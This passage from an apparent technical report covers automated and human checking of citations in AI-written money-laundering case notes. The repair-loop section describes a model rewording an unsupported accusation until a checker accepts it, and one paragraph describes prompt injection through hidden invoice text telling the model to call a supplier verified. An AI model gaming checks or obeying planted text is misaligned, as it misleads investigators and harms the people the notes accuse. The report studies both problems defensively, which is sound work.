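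The bank should still keep the full path between the record and the sentence. Wang and colleagues show how to reduce this path to the part that concerns evidence. In their example, they start with twenty connections, remove thirteen procedural ones, and add four possible shortcuts that skip intermediate steps to the remaining seven. A reviewer could work from the shorter version, but an engineer looking for the agent that introduced an error would need all twenty original connections.

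An agent can also cite an original record that it never opened, after reading another text that mentions it. *The Interface Is Downstream* (2026), a small pilot, calls this a relayed citation, and 20 of the 33 citations in the pilot were relayed. In a bank, the agent might read in an old case note that a court record confirms a conviction, and then cite the court record. Unless the agent has opened the court record in the current case, the software should reject this citation and the new note should cite the old case note instead.

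A second agent that checks the first helps only if it reads the source evidence itself. *A Design Space for Data Agents* (2026), an analysis of entries to a data-analysis competition, points out that several attempts based on the same prepared evidence inherit the same errors. Two agents that both read the combined profile P-03 will agree that B's director has a conviction, but their agreement is not further evidence of the conviction.

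*EviSearch* (2026), a system that extracts results from clinical trials, makes its combining agent extract each value from the document before showing it what two other agents found. A separate check then rereads the cited page. If the check cannot reproduce the value, the software marks the value as uncorroborated and sends it to a reviewer, even if the agents agreed. A bank could apply the same procedure to the amounts on scanned invoices and the names of directors.

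### Limiting the evidence for each section

Onweller and colleagues' results also suggest that the writing agent should not receive the whole case at once. The software can have it write one section at a time, with only the evidence for that section. That evidence would be the stored calculation and its rows for the deposits, and the payment record and the two register entries for Company B.

The agent should receive fewer items, but enough text from each. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, had a small model write research summaries and varied how much of each source it saw. When the limit rose from 400 to 1,500 characters per source, the share of cited claims with support rose from 45 to 58 percent. The gain was similar or larger when Chaganti supplied the papers that a human author had cited, so the model needed enough text from each source even when it had the right sources.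 The extra text always came from further into the document, so part of the benefit may come from reading past the abstract. Two automatic judges agreed on the improvement, but nobody compared their verdicts with human ones on these texts.

In a separate set of runs with short sources and short summaries, Chaganti also tested repairs made after the summary was written. Removing or rewriting poorly supported claims, or changing their citations, raised support from 44 percent to between 66 and 69 percent. But the share of reference sources cited fell from 39 percent to between 27 and 30 percent. Deleting an unsupported sentence from a case note can similarly remove a finding that the investigator needs, even when the right record was available to support it.

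Dividing the evidence can separate records that matter only in combination. If the article reporting the conviction goes to one section and the article reporting that it was quashed goes to another, the agent cannot connect them. The software should therefore group evidence by the person or company it concerns, including possible matches, and keep conflicting records together.

Some claims, such as the percentage in (3), also draw on several sections. The agent can write these last, using the finished claims (1b) and (2a) and their evidence items. If it receives only the claims' text, it is again working from a summary.

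## Checking by machine that the cited evidence supports the claim

An agent that receives the right evidence can still write a claim that the evidence doesn't support. A support check automatically tests whether the cited evidence supports the claim. A bank can run several checks on each claim, starting with simple lookups that are almost never wrong and ending with a large language model, which costs more and makes mistakes.

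### Four checks in order

The check that needs the least computing looks up each cited identifier in the case's evidence store. Ordinary software then compares the amounts, dates and names in the claim with the fields of the cited item. Next, a small entailment model estimates the probability that the cited text implies the claim. Finally, a large model assesses what the other checks can't settle, such as whether a set of facts justifies a conclusion. The software can stop at the first check that a claim fails.

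Different versions of the invented note would fail at different points:

| Check | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|
| Identifier lookup | Claim (6) cites a search that the agent never ran. |
| Field match | Claim (2a) gives the wire as $181,000 instead of $118,000, or cites the newspaper report instead of the payment. Claim (4) names a director whose entry shows that he resigned in 2024. |
| Small entailment model | Claim (5a) says that a court convicted John Smith, but the article says only that prosecutors charged him. |
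| Large model | Claim (7) cites A's certificate of incorporation, which gives no reason to think the deposits unusual. |

None of these checks catches the false match with the plumber in Leeds unless the note lists the identity link as a separate claim.

### Matching amounts, dates and names

The field match works best when each figure is already linked to the field it came from, as it is with placeholders. In free text, the software has to infer the field and is often wrong. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a commercial checker of the same name, which has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. In a test on 29,320 claims, the rule rejected 107 supported claims and caught only 29 unsupported ones. A correct claim can easily contain a number that its source doesn't. For example, the "90%" in claim (3) is rounded from 89.67, and the text of a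 newspaper article may not include its year of publication.

Language models have trouble with rounding too. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 marked claims as false if they involved any rounding, until the researchers changed its instructions. Most of the claims that a second model, Qwen3, marked as false also differed from the data only by rounding.

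Models also accept wrong figures, which is worse than rejecting rounded ones. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) checks figures that language models have calculated from company accounts. The accounts carry machine-readable labels, so VeriFin can look up the values itself. It takes the formula from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions, never from the answer, and a solver tests whether the answer fits the formula and values. If VeriFin can't establish a value or a formula, it gives no verdict.

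On 600 questions answered by the model Qwen3-30B, a language-model judge accepted 87 wrong answers and 166 right ones. VeriFin accepted no wrong answers and 304 right ones, but rejected 63 right answers. Across the tests, it sometimes rejected right answers because it had looked up the wrong year. When the stronger GPT-5.5 answered the same questions, the judge accepted only one wrong answer, but it accepted 31 wrong answers on another set of 403 questions. A bank's transaction table has labelled fields like those in the company accounts, so ordinary software should check the figures and dates, and models should check only the wording.

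### How accurate the models are

In 2024, MiniCheck showed that a small model trained on artificial examples could match GPT-4 at deciding whether a document supports a claim. It also introduced LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven datasets of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. AttributionBench, also from 2024, tests the same skill.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, compared MiniCheck with twelve general-purpose models on examples from these eleven datasets and three others. They scored the models by macro F1, which gives equal weight to performance on supported and unsupported claims. OpenAI's o1 came first with 88.7 out of 100 when its instructions included nine worked examples, and MiniCheck scored 81.2. On one dataset with financial tables and other structured data, o1 scored 75.1 and MiniCheck 59.3, where guessing would score about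 50. Training on examples that combine several documents raised a similar small model's score on that dataset from 58.5 to 66.0. A small checker is therefore a poor choice for checking claims against a table of fourteen deposits, though it may do well with a newspaper article.

Some of the apparent errors came from the human labels. Seo and colleagues found that about 16 percent of their 1,749 examples were ambiguous or had the wrong label. After they corrected or removed these, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among nine models. The most common source of ambiguity was missing context, such as when a claim includes a person's full name but the document includes only part of it. Case notes have the same problem when a source document identifies someone only as "J. Smith".

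The newest figures come from Hobbs and Hinson, who ran GauntletScore on the whole LLM-AggreFact test in November 2026. It combines two cheap models that return only verdicts and probabilities with one general-purpose frontier model:

| Checker | Supported claims it accepts | Unsupported claims it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model A | 89% | 67% |
| Cheap model B | 88% | 66% |
| Frontier model (sample of 2,992 claims) | 80% | 80% |
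| GauntletScore | 82% | 77% |

GauntletScore counts evidence against a claim only if two models agree. It therefore rejects fewer good claims than the frontier model does alone, but misses more bad ones. The average of the share of good claims it accepts and the share of bad claims it catches was 79.5 percent. This was narrowly the highest score on the public leaderboard, where the best published systems were within about a point of each other. The score varied widely between datasets, from 60 percent on answers to experts' questions to 91 percent on chains of reasoning. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they finalized the system before the test and released its verdicts on every claim.

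Checkers with similar average accuracy can also make different kinds of mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a much cheaper model that returns only a verdict and a probability. On 495 claims, accuracy averaged across supported and unsupported claims was 73.8 percent for Astra and 73.3 percent for Jev. But Jev passed 23 percent of the unsupported claims, compared with 14 percent for Astra. A bank that looked only at the average would see little reason to prefer Astra, even though an unsupported accusation in a case note does more harm than an unnecessary flag.

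Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims and Jev about 5 cents. Do Rosario and Atef, who work for an AI vendor, also tried sending Astra only the claims on which Jev was unsure. This cut the cost to $2.92 per thousand, but 19 percent of the unsupported claims passed. Sending Astra the same share of claims at random worked as well, so Jev's confidence did little to help choose them. Checking every claim in an eleven-claim note with Astra would cost about 10 cents, so a bank has little reason to economise. The lookup and the field match should still come first because they are more reliable.

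Larger models don't always give better verdicts. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), ten models judged the same claims from the same evidence. Their accuracy ranged from 72 to 85 percent on one dataset and from 48 to 72 percent on another. Among three Qwen models, the largest was the most accurate on the first dataset and the least accurate on the second.

Leung and colleagues' eight judges rejected many good citations but were better at spotting errors the researchers had planted. They rejected about 86 percent of the subtlest changes, such as crediting a statement to the wrong person, and nearly all negations. These rates are higher than those on LLM-AggreFact, perhaps because planted errors are often easier to see than ones a model makes. The planted errors were also all in one long report.

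*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) instructs its judge to return "supported" only if the cited passages establish the whole claim, and warns that a relevant passage is not necessarily evidence. Under this rule, sentence (2) fails if the payment record doesn't mention London. The instructions also state that a figure for one year doesn't by itself refute a claim about another. A judge of case notes needs to distinguish "contradicted" from "not established" in the same way, because the investigator should correct a contradicted claim but look for more evidence for an unestablished one.

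### A thousand claims

Suppose that an agent's notes contain 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong. A checker catches 80 percent of the wrong claims and mistakenly flags 4 percent of the rest:

```
wrong claims flagged      50 × 0.80  =   40
right claims flagged     950 × 0.04  =   38
all flags                 40 + 38    =   78
claims passed           1000 − 78    =  922
wrong claims passed       50 − 40    =   10
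```

About half of the flags are right. The error rate among the claims that pass is 1.1 percent, down from 5 percent before the check. If each note has eleven claims, the 1,000 claims come from about 91 notes, so up to one note in nine still contains an error that the checker missed.

The 4 percent is optimistic. The rates that Hobbs and Hinson measured would give very different results on the same 1,000 claims:

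| Checker | Flags | Correct flags | Errors among passed claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 78 | 40 (51%) | 10 of 922 |
| Cheap model A | 137 | 33 (24%) | 17 of 863 |
| GauntletScore | 211 | 39 (18%) | 11 of 789 |

GauntletScore would leave almost as few errors as the checker in the example, but a reviewer would get more than two flags per note, and fewer than one in five would be correct, so reviewers may stop taking them seriously. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools that look for invented references in scholarly writing, similarly concludes that the rate of false alarms determines whether a verifier is fit for use. A bank may do better than these figures suggest, since the field match can settle many claims before they reach a model.

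The same checker's flags are right less often when the agent makes fewer errors. If 10 of the 1,000 claims are wrong, the checker in the example flags 8 of them and about 40 correct ones, so only one flag in six is right. A bank therefore needs to know how often its own agent makes errors before it can predict how useful a checker will be.

### Sending a failed claim back to the model

When a claim fails a check, the software can start a repair loop. It returns the claim to the model and asks for a correction, giving a reason such as "Claim 2a gives the amount as $181,000, but evidence item E-007 gives $118,000." The model rewrites the claim, and the software runs the checks again.

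Models seem to correct more rejected answers when they are given a specific reason for the rejection. Hall and colleagues tested this on their 600 questions by asking three models to revise answers that VeriFin had rejected. When given a general request to correct the calculation, the models fixed between 7 and 26 percent of the answers, depending on the model. When the request included the conflicting values, they fixed between 41 and 57 percent on the first attempt. The two conditions used different sets of answers, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

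The message should also contain evidence that settles the question. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) replayed runs in which a Qwen model had reached an unsupported conclusion. The model corrected every selected claim when it received the missing evidence, but none when it received a reply with no information. This result comes from a single setup, and a second setup never produced the error.

It may be better to leave the failed sentence out of the message. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) reports experiments in which two models tried to prove mathematical theorems. Showing a model its own failed proof made it less likely to succeed and more likely to copy. Nobody appears to have tested this on case notes, but a developer could easily compare messages with and without the failed sentence.

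The main danger of a repair loop is that the model may reword a claim until it passes, without finding better evidence. Suppose the agent writes "B's director has a conviction for VAT fraud" and cites the newspaper report. The checker rejects the claim because the report doesn't mention B. The model then writes "B's director has links to a VAT fraud case". The new sentence is vaguer, so the checker may accept it, but the evidence is the same and the accusation is nearly as damaging.

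Repeated attempts also give a fallible checker more chances to make a mistake. Suppose that it passes 20 percent of unsupported claims and that each new wording has an independent chance of getting through. The probability that the claim passes on the original attempt or one of two rewrites is:

```
1 − (0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80)  =  0.488
```

A checker that catches 80 percent of unsupported claims would then stop only about half of them. In practice the attempts are not independent, because a checker that rejects one wording will often reject a similar one. But each message also gives the model information about why the checker rejected the claim. Leung and colleagues warn of a related problem in training, where a model rewarded by a lenient judge can learn to exploit the judge instead of citing better sources.

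A bank can test for this danger before it uses the loop. *EditPropBench* (2026), which measures how well models carry a changed fact through a scientific manuscript, first tests its scoring on programs that do no useful work. One returns an empty document, others add hedges but change nothing else, and another returns only the start of the text. If such a program scores well, the scoring is faulty. A bank could similarly add "reportedly" to every claim its checker has rejected and count how many then pass.

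The model can also get rid of an objection by deleting the claim. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) exposes such omissions by measuring both how many of a text's claims are right and how many of the available facts the text includes. Case-note software can compare the claims before and after the repair and show the investigator which ones the model removed or weakened. It should also keep each claim's original wording and the reason it was rejected.

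Other precautions follow from the arithmetic above. The software can allow one or two attempts to correct a claim before marking it as unsupported. A different model can make the final check, provided the writing model has never seen its objections. The software can safely correct a figure to match a stored field, but a person should review any new hedge or citation.

### An experiment on money-laundering alerts

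Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, tested several of these ideas together on the first decision about an alert: whether to dismiss it, monitor the customer or escalate it to an investigator. Their system collects evidence for each alert, including policies, customer details, transactions and similar earlier cases. Every item has an identifier. The model recommends a decision and writes its reasons, citing only this evidence. A verifier then checks that the cited identifiers exist and that amounts and dates match the evidence, and sends errors back for repair.

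The data are synthetic. The main dataset has more than 16 million transactions and 20,000 alerts, which its creators generated from a statistical model of confidential records at the Danish bank Spar Nord. Torres and colleagues also used AMLSim, a program that simulates customers and laundering schemes. They trained on the earliest alerts and tested on the latest 20 percent. Because the public data contain no investigators' notes, they generated short case summaries from the transaction figures.

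They compared the full system with a language model that had no retrieved evidence, and with a version that retrieved evidence but omitted the tests of changed facts described below:

| Measure | No retrieval | Retrieval | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation validity | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Evidence support | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Numerical inconsistency | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Invented policy | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
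| Escalation F1 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Numerical inconsistency is the rate at which amounts, totals, thresholds or the order of events conflict with the evidence. Invented policy is the rate at which claims cite a policy that isn't in the collection. Escalation F1 is a single score that falls with both missed suspicious alerts and unnecessary escalations. Among methods without language models, fixed rules scored 0.29, a conventional machine-learning model scored 0.51, and a model of the transaction network scored 0.56.

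Evidence support is the share of sentences whose names and figures appear in the items they cite. This is closer to matching fields than to testing meaning. "Company A wired $118,000 to Company B" and "Company B wired $118,000 to Company A" would both count as supported by the same payment record. Even by this lenient measure, about one in eight of the best system's sentences lacked full support.

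Retrieval produced the largest improvement, from 0.54 to 0.83, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the model without retrieval saw only a summary of the alert and some transactions, so it had little to cite. A bank's agent always retrieves evidence, so the improvement from 0.83 to 0.88 is more relevant.

The cause of that smaller gain is uncertain. Torres and colleagues describe the verifier and repair step as part of every version with a language model, but elsewhere they give it some of the credit for the full system's lower error rates. They identify the models only as a large one and a smaller, cheaper one, and they don't report how many alerts they ran. The results show that a research team can measure citations in this field, but they are weak evidence of how well a bank's system would do on scanned invoices, old case notes and news in several languages.

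### Removing a cited item and running the model again

Torres and colleagues also tested whether the model had used the evidence it cited. They removed an important cited item from the bundle and ran the model again. The model passed if it stopped citing the item and changed its reasons or decision in the expected direction. The score was 0.39 without retrieval, 0.57 with it and 0.76 in the full system, which therefore still failed about a quarter of the tests.

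The full system runs similar tests as it works. It proposes small changes to the facts, such as removing a pattern of deposits just below the reporting threshold, and a separate scoring program predicts whether the decision should change. The model then runs on the altered facts, and the system keeps the example only if the model's new reasons fit those facts.

For Company A, the software could remove the customer file, which describes A's business and expected cash. The agent should then drop claim (7), that the activity doesn't fit A's declared business, or ask for the file. If it repeats the claim unchanged, it must have based the claim on something else, perhaps a general assumption that fourteen cash deposits are suspicious. In that case, the agent cited the customer file without relying on it, even though the file may well support the claim.

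If two registry extracts name the same director, removing one should not change the note, even though the removed extract supports the claim. Language models can also give different answers to identical input, so the bank should first run the unchanged case several times to see how much the note varies when nothing is removed. Each test requires at least one more complete run, so it suits a sample of cases better than every alert.

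The removal test can't detect a false identity link either. If the software removes the article about the plumber in Leeds, an agent that relied on it will probably drop the claim about the director's conviction and pass the test.

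## Errors that remain when every citation is correct

Suppose that the false match with the plumber is gone and the agent's note on Company A now reads:

> In March 2026 Company A received 14 cash deposits totalling $131,600. On 30 March it wired $118,000 to Company B in London. The wire equals 90% of the cash.

Every claim cites a stored item that supports it, so citation validity, evidence support and citation coverage are all 100 percent. But the case also contains a January contract under which A buys card readers from B for $118,000, payable on 30 March. The agent retrieved the contract but left it out of the note.

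The contract explains the wire, which would otherwise look like the second half of a laundering scheme. It doesn't explain the cash, so the bank may still have reason to report A. As with the quashed conviction, a check that starts from the note's sentences can't find the contract's omission. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, similarly found that models that saw only a claim and its context had trouble identifying how a message misled, particularly when the answer depended on omitted information.

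### True sentences that mislead

The choice of dates can also mislead. "A's cash deposits rose from $22,000 in February to $131,600 in March" may be accurate, but most readers will take it as a sudden change. If A also deposited $127,000 in March 2025 and $119,000 in March 2024, the rise is seasonal. A narrow window can hide suspicious activity too. "A made no cash deposits in April" may be true, but it is a poor reason to close an alert about March.

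The bank can set the comparison periods in advance, such as the previous twelve months and the same month a year earlier, so that the agent can't choose them. Fixed periods will still miss a pattern that is older or runs through another account.

Another version of the note joins two true claims with "therefore": "Company A deposited $131,600 in cash in March. It was therefore able to wire $118,000 to Company B." The records show the deposits and the wire, but not that the wire depended on the cash. If Company A began March with $300,000 from its customers' card payments, it could have paid Company B without any of the cash.

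*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* gives an example from simulated patient records. An AI summary correctly reported an increase in a patient's diabetes medication but wrongly attributed it to worsening control of the disease. A clinician checked the full record and found that the dose went up because the patient had tolerated the lower one. Nobody had yet repeated the blood test that could have shown worsening.

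The software that splits the note can treat "therefore" and "because" as signs of a separate claim that needs its own evidence. For the wire, that evidence would include the account's balance before each deposit. This won't help if the agent puts the two facts side by side without a connecting word, as the first version of the note does, because readers may infer the connection themselves.

### Sources that are outdated, in conflict or false

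Suppose A declared its business on a form in 2021, when it sold only software, then submitted a new form in 2025 reporting that it had opened two shops that take cash. If the agent cites the 2021 form for claim (7), that the activity doesn't fit A's declared business, the citation is accurate but the judgement is out of date.

True information can mislead models when it doesn't apply to the question. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested six models on questions they had answered correctly without any context. Adding a true statement from outside the question's scope led them to choose the wrong answer it suggested 29 percent of the time on average. The rate was 73 percent for one model and between 16 and 26 percent for the other five. A false statement within the question's scope misled the models 75 percent of the time.

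Sources may also contradict each other. The contract describes the $118,000 as payment for card readers, but A may have told the bank it was a consultancy fee. The agent could cite either source accurately and ignore the other. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses the term "source blending" for merging conflicting sources into one conclusion without acknowledging the conflict. It counts contradictions about a central fact and significantly different figures as conflicts, but not differences in wording or level of detail. A bank's checker needs a similar exclusion, or it will flag almost every case.

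The right response depends on why the sources disagree. Two addresses for B may only mean that B moved, while two explanations for one payment need an investigator. Khatri (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, tested 11 models that choose the reason for a conflict from a fixed list, with options such as outdated information or a false source. The models chose the right reason in 50 to 67 percent of cases, and the dates of the sources had no measurable effect on their choices. Ordinary software should therefore compare the dates.

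A single source can be wrong even if nothing contradicts it. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes how a search engine advised people in May 2024 to put glue in pizza sauce and eat one rock a day. Both answers accurately repeated their sources, a joke on a forum and a satirical article. In a money-laundering case, the customer may have forged the source. If A and B wrote the contract in April to justify a payment they had made in March, a note that cites the contract will describe it accurately but help them justify the payment.

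Some documents may target the agent itself. For example, a customer could add a line of white text to an invoice that tells the model to describe the supplier as verified. This is called prompt injection. Torres and colleagues, who tested an agent on money-laundering alerts, name untrusted documents as a route for it. They recommend sanitising the input and accepting policy documents only from approved sources, but don't report testing either measure. Software can remove hidden text, but it would probably leave a paid article that praises A's honesty in ordinary prose.

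### CryptoAnalystBench

*CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, February 2026) examines what factual checks miss in long answers by AI agents. It covers cryptocurrency analysis, not bank investigations, but the agents do similar work. They call several tools, combine the results and write cited text.

The researchers started with questions from real users of a crypto assistant. They removed near-duplicates and questions that a model could answer without tools, and experts selected the final 198. The agent could use market-data services, web search, document retrieval, blockchain queries and code execution. Each of five models answered every question.

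A checking model then split the answers into claims and compared them with the tools' output. It classed a claim as exact if the output contained it, derived if it followed from the output by calculation or simple inference, and fabricated otherwise. Between 1.2 and 5.5 percent of claims were fabricated, depending on which model wrote the answers. In a second check, 87 to 97 percent of claims had citations.

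Human annotators still found recurring faults, which Eswaran and colleagues grouped into seven types. The table gives the share of answers with each type, from the lowest of the five models to the highest:

| Type of error | Share of answers | Equivalent in a case note |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated or undated information | 4.5–17.2% | The note presents A's 2021 form as its current business. |
| Inconsistent claims | 1.0–3.5% | One paragraph has 14 deposits and another has 15. |
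| Failure to reconcile sources | 5.6–9.6% | The note cites the contract and ignores A's statement that the wire was a consultancy fee. |
| Shallow synthesis | 0–2.5% | The note lists the deposits and the wire but never compares them. |
| Missing risk or mechanism | 9.6–16.7% | The note treats the cash as the source of the wire without stating that this is an assumption. |
| Overconfident prediction | 0–1.0% | "A will continue to launder money through B." |
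| Partial or misframed answer | 10.1–16.2% | The alert was about the cash, but the note discusses only the wire. |

In one example of unreconciled sources, an answer gave a token's record price as $0.195 without mentioning that another tool had returned $0.1812. In an example of outdated information, the agent took price changes from old web pages although a market-data service had supplied current ones.

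The frequencies are approximate because a language model, not the annotators, counted the errors across all the answers. It matched human labels 93.45 percent of the time. Its error rate of about 6.5 percent is higher than several of the rates in the table, so the figures for the rarest types are weak evidence.

The table also doesn't show that these errors are more common than fabrication, because its figures are per answer, while the fabrication rate is per claim. If 1.5 percent of claims are fabricated, independently of one another, an answer with 40 claims has a 45 percent chance of containing at least one fabricated claim.

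Better citation checks would catch some of these errors. In one of the inconsistent answers, the agent described an "inverted" chart pattern but cited sources that described the standard one. Checking whether the cited sources support the claim should reveal this mismatch, but it would not reveal that an answer left out half of what the user asked for.

### Reading from the evidence to the note

An evidence-to-note check lists the important items in the case and tests whether the note uses each one. It could flag the contract with B, or the article reporting that a court quashed a conviction, if the note left them out. Ordinary software can list every item that no claim cites, but many of these will be irrelevant, so a person or a model has to decide which ones matter.

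Measurements of omission come mainly from medicine, where language models now summarise patient records. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on such summaries. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that they flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a larger evaluation of 12,999 sentences, with an omission rate of 3.45 percent and a hallucination rate of 1.47 percent. A Japanese hospital found the reverse, with 19 hallucinations and one omission (*Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*).

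Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured whether automatic checkers notice omissions. They started with medical consultation notes that they had corrected and checked against the transcripts. They made 298 flawed copies by deleting one fact from each, and 202 others by adding or altering a fact. Each checker then scored a flawed note and its original, so guessing would rank the flawed note lower half the time.

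Eight checkers that assessed the whole note at once ranked the flawed version lower in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when it had an added or altered fact, but in only 50 to 63 percent when it was missing a fact, counting ties as half. Rewording the instructions or asking eight times instead of once helped little.

Listing the facts in the transcript first, and then looking for each one in the note, worked better. Fox and colleagues tried this in two ways. One used separate steps to list the facts, grade their importance and look for them, and flagged the note if any critical fact was missing. The other put the procedure into a single request and gave the model room to reason:

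| | Separate steps | Single request |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes missing a critical fact that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Intact notes that it flagged by mistake | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.05 |
| Content of the flag | The missing fact and its importance | A score |

Even the better method missed almost two thirds of the notes with an omission. On 261 notes from commercial products, the false alarm rate rose to 22 percent for the separate steps and 44 percent for the single request, because real notes leave out more than the test notes did. A bank would therefore have to set its thresholds using its own notes.

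Averaging the results can also hide a serious omission. Each transcript contained about 38 facts, so one missing fact barely changed the average. In a smaller test, flagging a note when any critical fact was missing caught 20.6 percent of omissions, while a threshold on the average caught 7.6 percent with the same rate of false alarms. A bank should likewise flag a note that leaves out one decisive contract, even if the note cites most of the other items.

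Both methods almost always failed when the deleted fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. The separate steps flagged none of 57 such notes, and the single request flagged four. In a case note, the agent might mention the contract in the background section but omit it from the paragraph on the wire transfer. A reader who goes straight to that paragraph would still get the wrong impression.

OmitEHR ranks sentences from a patient's record by how likely a doctor would be to include them in a summary. Lin, Welch and colleagues trained the ranking model on 5,000 hospital stays. A language model then checks whether an AI summary covers the 100 highest-ranked sentences. Two doctors reviewed ten possible omissions for each of 25 AI summaries. On average, at least one doctor confirmed 5.6 omissions per summary, but both confirmed only 2.8, so even experts often disagree about what a summary should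 contain. The doctors did not search the full records for other omissions, so we don't know how many the system missed.

A bank could train a similar model on its old case notes and the evidence behind them. The model would also learn the investigators' habits, so if they rarely mentioned innocent explanations, it would rank contracts low. The bank can reduce this risk by treating certain items as important in every case, such as contracts, the customer's own explanation and court rulings. Checking the evidence against the note would still miss any contract that the agent never retrieved.

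### Contradicting evidence, record dates and second sources

Torres and colleagues require their model to list supporting, contradicting and missing evidence in separate fields. If the agent concludes that the wire to B is suspicious, its output could look like this:

```
{
  "conclusion": "The wire to Company B is suspicious.",
  "supporting": ["E-007: wire", "E-021: cash total"],
  "contradicting": ["E-018: contract for card readers"],
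  "missing": ["proof of delivery", "source of the cash"]
}
```

The fields show a reviewer where to look for evidence on the other side of the case. An empty "contradicting" field implies that no such evidence exists, which someone can check against the evidence store. But the model may fill the field with a trivial objection and still omit the contract. Torres and colleagues describe a test with conflicting and incomplete evidence but don't report its results, so it is unclear how well their fields work.

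Each citation should also show the record's date, as in "customer form, May 2021", so that a reviewer can see that the record may be out of date. Software can add a warning if the case contains a newer version. Torres and colleagues exclude superseded policies where possible, but a bank should keep old customer forms because they show what A declared at the time.

The newest source is not always the best. *ConflictRAG* (2026) ranks sources by recency when they describe different periods, which suits a change of address. Ranking by recency works badly for a 2026 web page that copies a 2019 article, because the page's information dates from 2019.

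For facts that decide the case, the agent should look for a second, independent source. If the contract is the main reason to close the alert, an invoice from A adds little, because A could have forged both. A delivery record from the shipping company would be better evidence. Five newspapers that reprint one agency report count as one source. *ConflictRAG* gives credit to sources that agree with each other, but warns that this can favour an incorrect majority.

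There may be no second source, or the bank may be unable to request one without revealing its suspicions to A. The note should then make clear where the information came from: "A supplied a contract dated January 2026 for card readers worth $118,000. The bank has not confirmed delivery."

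## Reviewing a cited note

After the automatic checks, an analyst or quality reviewer has to approve the note. Most reviewers will open only some of the citations because they have a queue of similar notes waiting. The bank should decide in advance which claims they check first, and make the evidence for those claims easy to read.

### Which claims to check first

The reviewer should start with the claims the decision depends on. The reviewer can find them by imagining the note without each claim in turn and asking whether the decision would change. If Company B were in Manchester instead of London, the bank would probably make the same decision about Company A. Without claim (7), that the activity does not fit A's declared business, the bank might have no reason to suspect evasion. In a note that closes an alert, the decision usually depends on the reassuring claims, such as a clean news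 search or the customer's explanation of a payment.

| Order | What to open | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claims that decide the outcome | The customer file and policy behind claim (7), then the list of items that no claim cites | A newer customer form exists, or the list contains a contract that explains the wire. |
| 2. Identity links | Both original records, side by side | Only the name and age agree, or the citation leads to a combined profile. |
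| 3. Computed figures | The query's conditions and the rows they removed | The total includes a deposit that the bank reversed, or omits A's second account. |
| 4. Claims of absence | The search record | The agent misspelt A's name, a search timed out, or the agent dismissed an article without a reason. |
| 5. A random sample of the rest | The cited row or passage | The note puts B in London, but the cited payment record gives no address. |

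Identity links come second because one false link can make several later claims false. Software should draw the random sample because a reviewer who chooses the claims may pick those that are quick to check. If any claim fails the check, the reviewer should open the remaining citations or send the note back.

Errors in AI-written medical notes also cluster by type. *One note in three* (2026) describes an audit of 565 notes that three commercial products wrote from the same 142 consultations. Two AI models tried to refute each suspected error, and 31.3 percent of the notes had at least one error that survived this check. The errors clustered in allergy and medication details, invented patient identities, and physical examinations reported after telephone calls. Reporting an examination that could not have taken place is similar to reporting a news search that the agent never ran. The audit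 also found that the error rate depends heavily on the counting method, so a bank should adjust the order of review to the mistakes it finds in its own notes.

### How long a review takes

Suppose a note has 25 claims with one citation each, and a reviewer needs 40 seconds to open each citation, read the evidence and compare it with the claim.

```
all 25 claims     25 × 40 seconds  =  1,000 seconds  =  16 min 40 s
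8 claims           8 × 40 seconds  =    320 seconds  =   5 min 20 s
```

The eight claims could be two deciding claims, two identity links, two computed figures, one claim of absence and one claim chosen at random from the remaining 18. A reviewer with 20 notes a day would need about five and a half hours to check every claim, but less than two hours to check eight per note.

Forty seconds is plenty of time to check a payment row but too little to check an identity link. If each identity link takes three minutes, and each computed figure or claim of absence takes two, the short review takes 14 minutes and the full one about 25. The short review still saves about 11 minutes, but that is less than half of the full time instead of two thirds, because its eight claims include the hardest ones to check.

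Measured review times vary with the task. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) asked medical experts to check AI summaries of patients' notes and the links from each summary to its source, and to propose corrections. A typical summary had 150 words and its source had 300, and reviewing each pair took 10 to 25 minutes. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-written clinical notes, reports that editing a draft took an average of 4.5 minutes in simulations, but editing doesn't require comparing every statement with its source.

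The short review leaves 17 claims unopened. In the earlier example of a support check, 1.1 percent of the claims that passed were wrong. If those errors occur independently and are spread evenly across the claims, the chance that at least one of the 17 is wrong is:

```
1 − 0.989^17  =  0.17
```

About one note in six would therefore keep an error in a claim that nobody checked. In any single note, the random sample has only a 1 in 18 chance of including a given error among the 18 remaining claims. The sample is more useful over time, because 100 notes provide 100 randomly chosen claims, which give a rough idea of how well the agent handles routine facts.

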